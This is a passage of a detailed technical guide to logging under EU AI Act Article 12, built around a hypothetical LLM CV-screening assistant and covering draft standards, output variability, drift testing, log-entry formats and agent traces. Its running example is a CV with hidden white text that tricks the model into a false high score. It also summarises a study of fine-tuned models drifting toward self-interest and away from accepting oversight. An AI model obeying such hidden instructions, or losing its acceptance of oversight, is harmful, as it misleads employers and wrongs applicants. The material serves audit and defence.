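The draft also defines "software error" broadly, as an erroneous result from the use of software, where an error is a discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one. A score of 91 for an applicant without the required licence would therefore be an error, even though the program ran perfectly. The assistant can't detect this error by itself because it has no correct score to compare with its own. VDE's summary of what to log mostly covers failures that software can detect, and includes error codes, retry attempts and fallback mechanisms. None of these would appear when a hidden sentence raises a score.

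The difference between an outlier and an out-of-domain input is less clear from the headings. An outlier can reasonably be read as an extreme example of what the system normally handles, such as a 60-page CV, and an out-of-domain input as material the provider did not design the system for, such as a CV in a language it never tested. The same input could meet both conditions.

An entry about bias or drift summarises many scores. The log still has to include the individual scores so that an investigator who reads "applicants with career breaks now score four points lower" can check the calculation.

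The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 allows people to create log entries by hand and gives human overrides as an example. The recruiter's correction on 11 March could therefore be part of the log under the standard, even though it may fall outside the Act's duty to keep automatically generated logs.

### Risk as the criterion for selection

The list of conditions is long, and logging all of them in full would be expensive and intrusive. ISO/IEC 24970 requires the provider to consider risk when deciding which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones it should log. Risk also affects how often the system records inputs and outputs. The draft gives the example of logging more frequently during a cyberattack.

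A weakness of this approach, which the draft's introduction more or less acknowledges, is that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. A provider that has never thought of hidden text will not identify it as a risk, and so may not log it.

The documentation rules provide a partial safeguard. Where applicable, the provider must explain and justify its criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. It must also justify any limits on logging due to storage, processing power or privacy, recommend how often to monitor and log, and specify the structure of the log data. Suppose the software company leaves the full text of CVs out of its logs to protect applicants' privacy. That may be sensible, but the company would have to record the decision and its reasons, and an authority could then ask whether it had considered keeping the text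 for a few weeks.

### Timestamps and failures of the logger

Under the draft, entries about events *should* have a timestamp, which is a recommendation, but any timestamp included *shall* be as accurate and precise as the type of event and the system's purpose require. The draft also recommends the ISO 8601-1 format, used in the invented entry's timestamp, 2026-03-10T09:14:09.108Z, and calls for a way to determine the time zone if the timestamp omits it. Where technically feasible, entries should appear in the same order as the events.

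The provider therefore has to choose a level of precision and justify it. Timestamps in whole seconds are enough to show on which day a recruiter corrected a score, but if an agent searches a document, calls a tool and makes a decision within the same second, all three entries will carry the same time and the timestamps will not show their order.

The logger can also fail, and ISO/IEC 24970 has a subclause on monitoring it for anomalies, though the free sample doesn't include the text. The documentation rules in the sample do require the provider to specify how the system handles failures, such as when the log's memory is full. For the screening assistant, someone has to decide in advance whether it stops scoring applications or continues without a record. Stopping delays applicants, which is inconvenient the day before a deadline, but if the assistant continues, it might reject 600 people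 in a day without leaving any evidence of how it did so.

### Traceability and severity in the European draft

prEN 18229-1 supplies the definition of traceability that the Act lacks. Under a note on Article 12, traceability is the ability to reconstruct from automatically generated logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". An account is sufficient if an authority or the provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

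The definition is useful but fairly narrow. If the software company quietly replaced model version 4.2 with an unapproved version, a log that met the definition should reveal it. But the log might not reveal the effect of the hidden sentence. On 10 March the assistant ran its approved version and scored a CV as intended, so the log could show full conformity even though the score was badly wrong. The definition also doesn't require the account to be sufficient for deployers or applicants, although a separate clause in the draft covers events that help deployers monitor the system.

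The draft links the level of traceability to the harm that could result. The provider must identify hazardous situations, meaning circumstances that expose people to a potential source of harm, then answer a table of questions about them. The first question is whether any of the harm would be irreversible. If so, the provider must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The free sample of the draft includes only this row of the table, so it is unclear which other characteristics count or what they require.

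Even this one row could matter a good deal for recruitment. The draft's definition of harm includes interference with fundamental rights, whether or not the affected person is aware of it. If the assistant marks a woman down for a career break, she may never learn why she was rejected, and someone else will have the job by the time anyone notices the pattern. If a provider accepts that such harm is irreversible, keeping logs for six months may not be enough.

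The draft is more restrictive about security threats. A vulnerability in the AI system is a hazard only if it is itself a source of harm to people. A CV with hidden instructions would probably not qualify if it only wasted ten minutes of a recruiter's time. It could qualify if an unlicensed nurse reached a hospital ward as a result, or if an honest applicant lost a place on a shortlist with a fixed number of places.

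### Events for the screening assistant

The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows five classes of events. Two cover hazardous situations, and the others cover potential substantial modifications, post-market monitoring and monitoring by deployers. The five classes closely follow the purposes in Article 12(2). The draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that fails to happen.

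The table applies both drafts to the screening assistant. The free text does not assign particular events to classes, so the last column is an interpretation of the headings.

| Event | Logging condition (ISO/IEC 24970) | Likely class (prEN 18229-1) |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant scores an application | User request and outcome | Post-market monitoring |
| Software extracts almost no text from a CV | Outlier input | Hazardous situation |
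| A CV contains text in the same colour as the page | Potential attack | Hazardous situation, if people could be harmed |
| A CV is in an untested language | Out-of-domain input | Monitoring by the deployer |
| Scores fall for applicants with career breaks | Unwanted bias | Hazardous situation |
| Model version 4.3 replaces 4.2 | None by name | Potential substantial modification |
| A recruiter changes a decision | Human oversight | Monitoring by the deployer |
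| Recruiters make no corrections for a week | None by name | Monitoring by the deployer |

To choose among these, the provider would start from the harm. One hazardous situation is that the assistant rejects a qualified person because it could not read the CV. Some applicants upload a scanned page, which is a picture, so the software finds no text in it. The model then receives an almost empty document and gives it a very low score. Suppose this happens to 1% of applicants, or 20 a day. Nobody would notice from the totals, because the number of daily rejections normally varies by about that much (its standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or roughly 20). Counting the characters in each extracted CV takes almost no computation and identifies every case. The provider clearly should log this event, and the employer should send those applications to a person.

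Logging version changes is just as easy to justify. It takes one entry per update, and without it an investigator could not connect a shift in scores to the update that most likely caused it. The European draft adds something practical here, since no heading in the international draft's list of conditions mentions updates.

Other choices about what to log are less clear-cut. Recording how long a recruiter spends on each application would help to show whether people review the assistant's suggestions or just accept them, but it amounts to surveillance of staff. A provider could reasonably leave it out and use the last row of the table, the absence of corrections, instead. If recruiters who normally make dozens of corrections a week suddenly make none, either the assistant is performing unusually well or they have stopped checking it. That absence is an event under the European definition,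 but the software will record it only if someone has set how long a period without corrections must last to count.

If the provider lists manipulated applications among its hazardous situations, it should store the full text of every CV, because that text is the main evidence. Otherwise, it can justify a much smaller entry. prEN 18229-1 has a subclause on continual reassessment of events to log, so a provider that learns of the March incident should reconsider what it records. It could add a check for hidden text and keep the full CV whenever the check finds something. The freely available text of the draft does not specify how often the provider must reassess or what should prompt it. Reassessment improves only future entries, so it could not recover the CV from 10 March if the log had not kept it.

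### Does the request lead back to Article 12?

Mahale objects that the delegation to standards is circular, because the Act refers to the standard and the request for that standard, M/613, refers back to the Act. The record-keeping section of M/613 is only 32 words long. It calls for specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12" and specifies no log content of its own.

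Mahale acknowledges that the same formula appears elsewhere in M/613, including the sections on risk management and cybersecurity, so its brevity on logging is not unusual. But the Commission was more specific about accuracy. That section requires providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics, and warns against confusing accuracy in the Act's sense with statistical accuracy. The Commission gave the standards bodies no similar detail on what a log entry should contain.

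The objection is somewhat overstated, because M/613 also calls for every standard to include technical specifications with an appropriate level of detail and, where applicable, objectively verifiable criteria. The Commission let the standards bodies decide what to specify, but a logging standard that only repeated Article 12 would not meet these general requirements.

Mahale wrote without access to the text of prEN 18229-1 and acknowledged that it might narrow the argument. The freely available parts of the two drafts do narrow it. They define an event and traceability, list conditions for logging, link irreversible harm to longer retention, and require the provider to justify what it leaves out. This gives workable meanings to "events" and "traceability", the two parts of Article 12 that were hardest to apply to a CV score.

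The drafts do less to address Mahale's main concern, whether a record can show what caused a particular output. The European definition of traceability covers versions and intended purpose. The international draft requires the system to link related events only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible, and the provider makes the first judgement on all three. A provider could follow the freely available text of both drafts, record every score with its model version, and still be unable to show that one white sentence produced the score of 91. The full text of ISO/IEC 24970 includes a list of required information that might partly address this, but VDE's summary of it does not mention prompts or the content of documents.

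## Defining expected behaviour and normal variation

Software can flag a logged CV score of 91 as a deviation only if someone has supplied a standard of comparison. The log entry alone does not provide one, because a CV has no correct score until someone decides what it should be.

The employer should write down the standard before looking at the results, because people who choose it afterwards can justify almost any score. When the model update lowers scores for applicants with a career break by four points, the team might conclude that the old scores were too generous. If the employer had already written that a break alone should not change a score by more than one point on average, the team would have to treat the drop as a deviation and explain it.

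### Four yardsticks

| Yardstick | Example | Catches | Misses | The log must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Nobody without a required licence is shortlisted | Clear breaches, one output at a time | Faults nobody foresaw | The facts the rule refers to, the output, the rule's version |
| Reference period | 20% of applicants reached the shortlist in January and February | Changes across many outputs | Faults already present in that period | Ordinary outputs, with date, job and configuration |
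| Test set | Pairs of invented CVs, one clearly stronger | Changes in the system itself | Trouble with CVs unlike the test ones | Each test run, marked as a test, with the expected answer and configuration |
| Human reviewers | A recruiter changes shortlist to reject | Errors that take knowledge of the job to recognise | Outputs nobody reviews, and the reviewers' own errors | The decision, the reason, and whether the reviewer saw the score first |

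The licence rule would have caught the injected CV on 10 March, a day before the recruiter did. Separate software would have to check for the licence, because the hidden sentence had already misled the model.

A reference period takes little work because it requires no correct answers, but it cannot distinguish a change in the system from a change in the applicants. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) groups a provider's unannounced update and a shift in the inputs as the same class of failure, and notes that monitoring error rates will reveal neither. A fixed test set can tell them apart. If the shortlisting rate falls while the test CVs score as before, the applicants have probably changed.

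It is hard to build a test set when the correct answers are uncertain. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by writing CVs whose relative strength is known. They generate a CV that meets exactly the required qualifications for a real job advertisement, then remove some of those qualifications to make a weaker candidate or add preferred ones to make a stronger candidate. They also reword a CV without changing its qualifications and add different demographic signals to each copy, so that a valid screener should have no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of unequal pairs. The method covers only pairs in which one candidate has all of the other's qualifications and more, and few real applicants differ in this way, so a high score is only a minimum requirement.

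Castleman and colleagues built their pairs partly because they consider human ratings and past hires a poor baseline, since recruiters also make invalid and biased decisions. Recruiters may also disagree with each other. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) simulated this with three language models as judges, and their final judgements differed on 39% of CVs. That figure is for models, so the employer should measure disagreement among its own recruiters by giving two of them the same fifty CVs without the scores. The fifty should include some of the 600 applications the assistant rejects each day, because no recruiter would otherwise see them.

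### Four kinds of deviation

The score of 91 for an applicant without a licence is a single wrong output, while the four-point drop for applicants with career breaks is a change in the pattern of outputs.

The assistant can also give different answers to the same input. Suppose it shortlists applicants who score 75 or more and rejects those below 45. An applicant uploads her CV twice by mistake, and the two copies score 78 and 52. Either score might be defensible alone, but together they show that the assistant's judgement of her is unreliable. Finding such cases requires a way to identify identical documents in the log.

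An input can also fall outside the intended use. A manager uploads appraisals of current staff to help decide whom to make redundant, and the assistant returns scores that look normal. Every one of those scores is a deviation if the written standard requires the assistant to refuse anything except a job application.

CVs that present the same facts in different layouts are neither identical inputs nor entirely different ones. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), Chen and Xiao wrote 102 invented candidate profiles for 17 occupations and presented each in five ways, including plain bullet points, paragraphs and text with layout errors. They scored each CV separately, then checked whether the preference between two candidates stayed the same when the presentation changed. Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate language model tested,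 changed 29.6% of its preferences, and Gemma-2-2B changed 45.6%. All the models were small, and about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified candidates, for whom a tiny difference in score is enough to count as a change. Even so, an employer would be unwise to assume that layout doesn't matter.

A stable method can still perform poorly, though. In the same study, a simple keyword-matching method changed only 4% of its preferences but picked the stronger candidate less than half the time.

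### Why the same CV can get different scores

A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved when the software picks a language model's next token (a word or part of one). If the model gives token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose a model is scoring a CV, and the first digit of the score can be either 7, with a logit (raw score) of 2, or 6, with a logit of 1. At temperature 1 the software picks the 7 about 73% of the time, and at 0.5 about 88%. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, so the same CV should get the same score every time.

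In practice it may not, because computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can alter the order of addition. A CV's score can therefore depend on how busy the supplier's server is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which a model received the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Once the engineers had made the calculation independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses matched. The fix also made the model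 slower. In a separate speed test, work that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Hardware also affects outputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, compared with less than 2 for a similar model that does not write out long reasoning. A long chain of reasoning gives a small rounding difference more chances to change a word and everything after it. Reusing stored calculations from earlier requests also causes variation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studied this by sending requests one at a time so that batching could not affect the results.

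Rounding matters most when no next token is strongly favoured. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found significant variation for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and almost none near 0 or 1. The assistant's outputs therefore probably vary more for borderline CVs than for obvious ones.

The third cause is an unannounced change of model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their models through an API, a connection for other software. All nine had dated or versioned model names, but only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" while moving it through several versions. Fixing the temperature does not help, because it controls sampling, not which model answers. The employer should request a dated version and log the model name that the API returns.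 According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI also offers a "system fingerprint" field that helps customers track changes on OpenAI's side.

A model service may change even when its name stays the same. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent hourly requests to 189 model services for more than four months and recorded the probabilities for a single token of output. They identified nine likely changes across 14 services at one provider and 11 across 71 services at another. The method detects changes in hardware and software as well as in the model, so some of these changes may have had little effect on users.

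One odd result is weak evidence of an unannounced change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that generated code passed every test one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of changes in the supplier's infrastructure. Ordinary variation could explain the failure equally well, and distinguishing the two would require repeating the request several times on both days.

### Measuring the variation before setting a threshold

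To measure normal variation, the employer can take 100 stored CVs that cover its main jobs and the full range of scores, and run each ten times with the same model version and prompt. The runs should be spread over busy and quiet hours on several days, since ten runs in one minute may share the same server conditions. This makes 1,000 runs, half the assistant's normal daily load.

Suppose repeated scores for the same CV have a standard deviation of 3 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.2, and about one difference in twenty will exceed 8 points by chance. An alarm at 5 points would flag nearly a quarter of CVs when nothing had changed. A CV that averages 78, three points above the shortlist line, would still miss the shortlist about one time in six. The employer may want to send everyone near the line to a recruiter, whatever alarm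 threshold it chooses.

How many runs are enough depends on the comparison. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, recommends a small pilot followed by a simple rule:

number of runs = 4 × (variance between runs of the same item) / (variance between items)

The factor of 4 comes from the target that 80% of the variation in the averaged results should reflect real differences between items. If typical CVs differ with a standard deviation of 15 points, the rule gives 4 × 9/225, or 0.16, so one run is enough. If the employer is comparing versions of one CV that differ by only 2 points, it gives 4 × 9/4, or nine runs. Żatuchin found a similar contrast in real data, where one or two runs were enough for 250 distinct questions but five runs were far too few for five versions of one question. The data all concern brand recommendations, and Żatuchin is affiliated with a company that sells a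 product using the protocol. Żatuchin also withdrew an earlier version's recommendation of fixed numbers of runs after finding that it rested on synthetic data.

Running the same CV repeatedly does not capture the variation that comes from trivial differences between CVs. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the effect of demographic cues on screening scores with a "noise floor" obtained by swapping names and introducing typographical changes. If a typing error moves a score by four points, a four-point effect from a career break is harder to interpret. That effect could still be unlawful, because career breaks, unlike typing errors, are not spread more or less randomly among applicants.

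### An early comparison of ChatGPT versions

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks at a temperature of 0.1, and included a small measurement of normal variation. On 1,506 opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. When the researchers ran each version twice, answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Random variation therefore could not account for most of the change between versions. Because the rate of random variation also changed, an employer should measure it again after an update instead of reusing the old figure.

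Other results from the study show that whether a model seems to have improved or declined can depend on what is measured. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around the code. With the extra text removed, the share that passed the tests rose from 52% to 70%. On medical exam questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only about four points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, some for the better and some for the worse. Logging only the average would miss most of those changes.

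### An instrument that states its own resolution

Chen and colleagues did not work out how small a change their tests could detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, October 2026) reports this limit for its own tests as part of the result. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or declining power it does not need.

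The instrument has three sets of questions. Two of them, on self-interest and on accepting human oversight, each contain 30 questions, with six wordings per question. The third contains 35 harmful requests. A separate language model classifies the responses. Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, after further training on 6,000 medical answers. The share of subtly harmful answers ranged from none to all across versions of the training set. The version with no harmful answers served as the reference, which separated the effect of the harmful content from the effect of further training itself.

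Kaplan first tested each model against itself by having it answer every question twice. In 40 such comparisons on self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, which is what chance would produce. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness and little from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier.

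Kaplan then calculated the smallest change the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error (the typical random error in a result). For self-interest, this was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. A tester needs four times as many questions to halve these figures.

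The main results for Qwen's self-interest are below, in percentage points relative to the reference. A negative number means the model declined unneeded resources or power less often.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, a model whose training answers were 75% harmful looked unchanged, and Kaplan found that any real change was probably within 3 points. With reasoning off, the same model shifted by 30 points. The 4.7-point change at 25% harmful answers was too small to distinguish from zero with this instrument.

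Kaplan's method can be applied to a CV-screening product, but its numbers cannot, because Kaplan tested neither large models nor updates by suppliers, and readings from different servers varied by up to 3 points. The employer could score 100 pairs of CVs, identical except for a career break, on the old and new model versions. Each pair takes four runs (two CVs on two versions), so if one run has a standard deviation of 3 points, the change in the gap has a standard deviation of 3 × √4, or 6. Averaged over 100 pairs, the standard error is 0.6, and the smallest detectable change is about 1.7 points. The test would easily detect a four-point penalty, provided the penalty is similar for most CVs. The log should also record whether reasoning was on and the limit on how long the model could reason, because a supplier that lowers this limit to save money may change the scores without changing the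 model.

Reporting a separate result for each disposition is safer than one overall score. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no clear change across seven dispositions combined, although self-interest alone fell by about 18 points.

### When the reference period is already faulty

If the assistant has marked down candidates for career breaks since its first day, comparing its later behaviour with January and February will not reveal the problem. The review *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024) explains that screening models often reflect institutional bias because developers train them on previous hiring decisions. Recruiters at the same employer may share that bias, so their agreement with the assistant is weak evidence that its behaviour in those months was sound.

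Before adopting a reference period, the employer should therefore check it against something that does not depend on its own history. The matched pairs provide one such check, because two CVs that differ only in an irrelevant respect should score the same whatever happened in January. Recruiters can also review a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores. If they would have kept 20 out of 200, roughly 60 of the 600 people rejected each day may need another review, and the "normal" rejection rate of 30% is too high to use as a target.

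The employer can exclude days with known faults, such as an outage or a burst of manipulated CVs, but it should record each exclusion and the reason, because otherwise someone could make the assistant look steady by excluding its worst days.

Updating the baseline each month can hide a slow decline. If one group's scores fall by half a point a month, each month looks much like the last, but after eight months the group has lost four points. A fixed baseline shows the decline, though it becomes less relevant as jobs and applicants change. The employer can keep both baselines and rerun the original test CVs alongside newly written ones.

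If the check finds a fault, the employer should correct the assistant and start a new reference period. The employer should keep the records from the old period, labelled as faulty, because people the assistant rejected during those months may still ask why.

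## Choosing what each entry contains

A field belongs in the log if an investigator would need it to answer a question that is likely to come up. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12, describes a similar method, in which a company lists the situations that could lead to harm, asks its developers whether existing logs would track the events behind each one, and defines new entries for any events the logs would miss.

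To complete the entry for application 48817, we will assume that the assistant also looks up a scoring guide for nursing posts in an index (a searchable store of the employer's documents) and adds up months of employment with a small calculator tool. We will also assume that the employer already runs the licence rule as separate software.

### Fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Question that nobody could answer without it |
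|---|---|
| Request, application and session identifiers | Which network request, login and correction belong to this score? |
| Times received and answered | Did the score come before or after the prompt changed? |
| CV text as the model received it | Did the CV contain an instruction to the model? |
| System prompt, with the vacancy's requirements filled in | Which requirements did the model score against? |
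| Retrieved documents | Did the model read the current scoring guide or an old one? |
| Model version requested and version returned | Did a different model answer from the one the employer asked for? |
| Prompt, index and software versions | What changed just before the scores shifted? |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | How much could chance have moved the score? |
| Full output, score and group | Did the model misjudge the applicant, or did software misread its answer? |
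| Filters applied | Did software remove or alter any text on the way? |
| Tool calls and results | Did the error start in the model or in a tool? |
| Check that flagged a deviation | Which rule did the output break, and which version of it? |
| Human decision and reason | Did a person agree, and on what grounds? |

The entry has to contain the CV text as the model received it, because a CV with hidden text or scanned pages looks quite different to a recruiter who opens the file. The employer should also keep the file and note which version of the extraction software read it.

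It is safer to log the finished text of the system prompt than its version number. A version number identifies the text only if someone has archived every version and the software adds nothing to the prompt. The assistant's prompt includes the requirements of each vacancy, so version 17 produces one text for a nursing vacancy and another for an accounting vacancy.

Retrieved documents need similar care, since the index can change while the model and prompt stay the same. If somebody replaced the nursing guide on 9 March, its title alone would not show which version the model read the next morning. The entry should include the guide's version and the passage the search returned.

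An employer that uses a model to score job applicants needs to log the model's whole answer as well as the number the software extracted from it. If the model writes "9.1 out of 10", software that expects a score out of 100 may read a 9 and reject the applicant. If the log holds only the 9, the model will appear to have judged the applicant harshly.

Checks should leave an entry even when an application passes. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an application without a flag passed the licence rule or never went through it.

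*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the Act, has a shorter list of six mandatory fields: the system's identifier, a timestamp, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. It also reports a gap if logs lack a usable link to the system's version. An employer that logged only these fields would know who handled the score of 91, but not why the recruiter overturned it.

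### The finished entry

All values below are invented.

```
ENTRY 48817-1   The assistant scores the application
Request             7f3a-0192
Application         48817, ward nurse
Received            2026-03-10T09:14:07.212Z
Answered            2026-03-10T09:14:09.108Z
CV file             stored file F-48817; extraction software 2.3
CV text sent        stored text T-48817; 6,140 characters, complete
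System prompt       version 17; finished text P-48817
Retrieved document  nursing scoring guide, version 5, section 2
Index version       2026-03-09
Model requested     4.2
Model returned      4.2
Settings            temperature 0.2; seed 1184;
                    reasoning on, limit 500 tokens
Filters             date of birth removed before scoring (filter 1.4)
Tool call           months employed, 2019-02 to 2025-11; result 81
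Written reasoning   stored text W-48817
Full output         "Score: 91. Meets all listed requirements."
Score and group     91, shortlist

ENTRY 48817-2   Software checks the result (follows 48817-1)
Time                2026-03-10T09:14:09.420Z
Check               licence rule, version 3
Result              failed: no licence number in CV
Action              flag added; group unchanged

ENTRY 48817-3   A recruiter decides (follows 48817-1)
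Time                2026-03-11T10:26:41.000Z
Session             s-5520
Decided by          recruiter 07 (pseudonym)
Seen beforehand     score and flag
Decision            shortlist changed to reject
Reason              no licence
```

The record has three parts because the recruiter decided a day after the assistant did. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) recommends sealing the original record and putting later information in linked records, so that nobody has to alter the original.

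Each entry holds references to the long texts, which are stored separately. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for data about running software, recommends this arrangement for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes. An analyst can then compare scores by month without opening any CVs, and an investigator with permission can follow the reference to the sentence in white text.

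The seed is a number that starts the random selection of tokens. Reusing it makes the same result more likely but does not guarantee it, so the employer still needs to log the output.

### When the system is an agent

An agent needs an entry for each step. Suppose the provider replaces the assistant with a coordinating agent that gives work to two others. For the same application, the harness might record this:

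| Step | Parent | What ran | What it received | What it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Coordinator | Application 48817 | Score 91, shortlist |
| 2 | 1 | CV reader | CV text, including the white sentence | "Meets every requirement, including the licence" |
| 3 | 1 | Licence checker | The CV reader's summary | "Licence confirmed" |

The parent column shows which step started each of the others. No step has the licence checker as its parent, so if the log is complete, the checker never called a tool to search the nursing register. It confirmed the licence because the CV reader's summary mentioned one. Only the CV reader received the white sentence, so an investigator who had only the coordinator's record would see two favourable reports and a score that seemed to follow from them.

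Greptime (2026), a database company, points out that conventional tracing has standard records for web requests and database queries but none for starting an agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans (records of single operations) for this, with fields for the agent's identifier, name and version and for the conversation it belongs to. Nested spans show that the licence checker ran while the coordinator was working, but not what the coordinator requested or whether it used the answer, so the log also needs the exact messages between the agents.

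AI systems often seem to leave such steps out of their logs. For *AIReg-Bench* (2025), legal experts assessed AI systems' documentation against the Act. A language model then summarised their comments, and its summary for Article 12 gave the frequent failure to log intermediate steps as the main weakness.

Even a carefully built harness may not keep the full record of a decision in one place. In *What is the equivalent of a transaction log for agent systems?*, a thread on the forum of the agent-software company LangChain, one answer describes two separate records. A chain of checkpoints holds the agent's state and what it decided to do next. A trace holds the exact prompt, the model's settings and its raw reply. An employer that exported only the checkpoints would know that the agent shortlisted the applicant but not what the model had read.

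The gaps widen when several organisations are involved. The nursing regulator holds the log of searches of its register, the model's supplier holds its server logs, and the employer's recruitment software holds the corrections. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that such workflows have no shared mechanism for combining evidence from different organisations. As a partial remedy, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) suggest in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that each organisation could publish a signed reference to its own entry, along with a few details that are safe to share, such as the model version. Others could then confirm that the entries match without reading confidential material.

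Solozobov's *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) is more pessimistic. It argues that agents spread a decision over many steps, scatter the evidence and leave it unclear who is responsible. It concludes, from analysis rather than measurement, that an agent system can't fully supply any of the six kinds of evidence in the paper's schema. That conclusion seems too strong for an employer that runs all three agents in one harness, because the employer could at least record every input and time, but it is more plausible once agents call other companies' services.

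### Three published formats

An employer need not invent its own field names. The three formats below cover different parts of the finished entry.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes single calls to a model. In the version from before the project moved the conventions elsewhere, only the type of operation and the provider's name are required in every case. The requested model's name is required if available, and the temperature and the name of the model that answered are recommended. Prompts, replies, tool arguments and tool results are recorded only if a developer turns them on, because they are often large and sensitive.

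Solozobov's Decision Event Schema describes single decisions, whether a model, a fixed rule or a person makes them. Solozobov looked at more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined the model's output, the rules applied to it, the links between systems and the human oversight. The schema has ten required fields, including the output and whether a person overrode it. When a person overrides an automated decision, the schema also requires the original output, the new output, the time, who made the change and why.

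Ojewale and colleagues describe events over the life of a system, including training runs, evaluations, deployments, configuration changes and incidents, along with approvals and waivers by named people. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank has to find out which model and prompt were live at the time, who approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change.

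| Item | OpenTelemetry | Decision Event Schema | Audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV text | Off by default | Hash, if it contains personal data | Hash or redacted summary, with a pointer to fuller logs |
| System prompt | Text off by default | Hash of the active configuration | Template identifier, when the configuration changes |
| Model | Requested and returned names | Identifier, except in the lightest records | Identifier |
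| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and others | No separate field | When the configuration changes |
| Output | Off by default | Always | Hash or redacted summary |
| Automated check | Score, label and explanation | Alerts for thresholds crossed | Safety filter and drift events |
| Recruiter's correction | No field | Person, time, reason, old and new result | No dedicated event |
| Approval of a new version | No field | No dedicated field | Person, reason and conditions |

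With their default settings, all three formats would lose the white sentence. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. It can confirm that a CV kept elsewhere is the one the model scored, but nobody can recover the CV from it. An employer could therefore log the hash and rely on the copy in its recruitment database, as long as it kept both that copy and the extraction software.

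Solozobov's schema offers light, medium and full records, and another weakness here is that it reserves the full record for high-stakes or anomalous decisions. The injected CV did not appear unusual when the assistant scored it. Solozobov advises at least the medium record for all decisions by high-risk systems, which would cover recruitment. But the medium record still holds a hash instead of the CV, and Solozobov acknowledges that the schema cannot capture how a model turned an input into an output.

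Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that their trail establishes the order of events, not their causes. If scores fell an hour after an approved prompt change, the trail would give good reason to suspect the change but would not prove that it caused the drop.

The employer would probably do best to use OpenTelemetry's names for the model call, with content capture switched on and sent to the separate store, and then add Solozobov's override fields and the approval events from the audit trail. *Traccia* (2026) suggests that this is practical, since it extends OpenTelemetry with hashes of inputs and outputs, the system's risk class under the Act, the reviewer's identity and the approval decision.

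The names may still change. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* states that the project has moved these conventions to their own repository. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June and reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list already includes several deprecated names, including an older field for the provider. The employer should record which version of the conventions it used, or a search for a new name will miss entries logged under the old one.

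### Failures of delegation and oversight

A log can hold every input and output and still miss a failure in how people used the system. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation and oversight that nobody really exercised. It proposes a minimum set of six further records. For the screening assistant, they might look like this:

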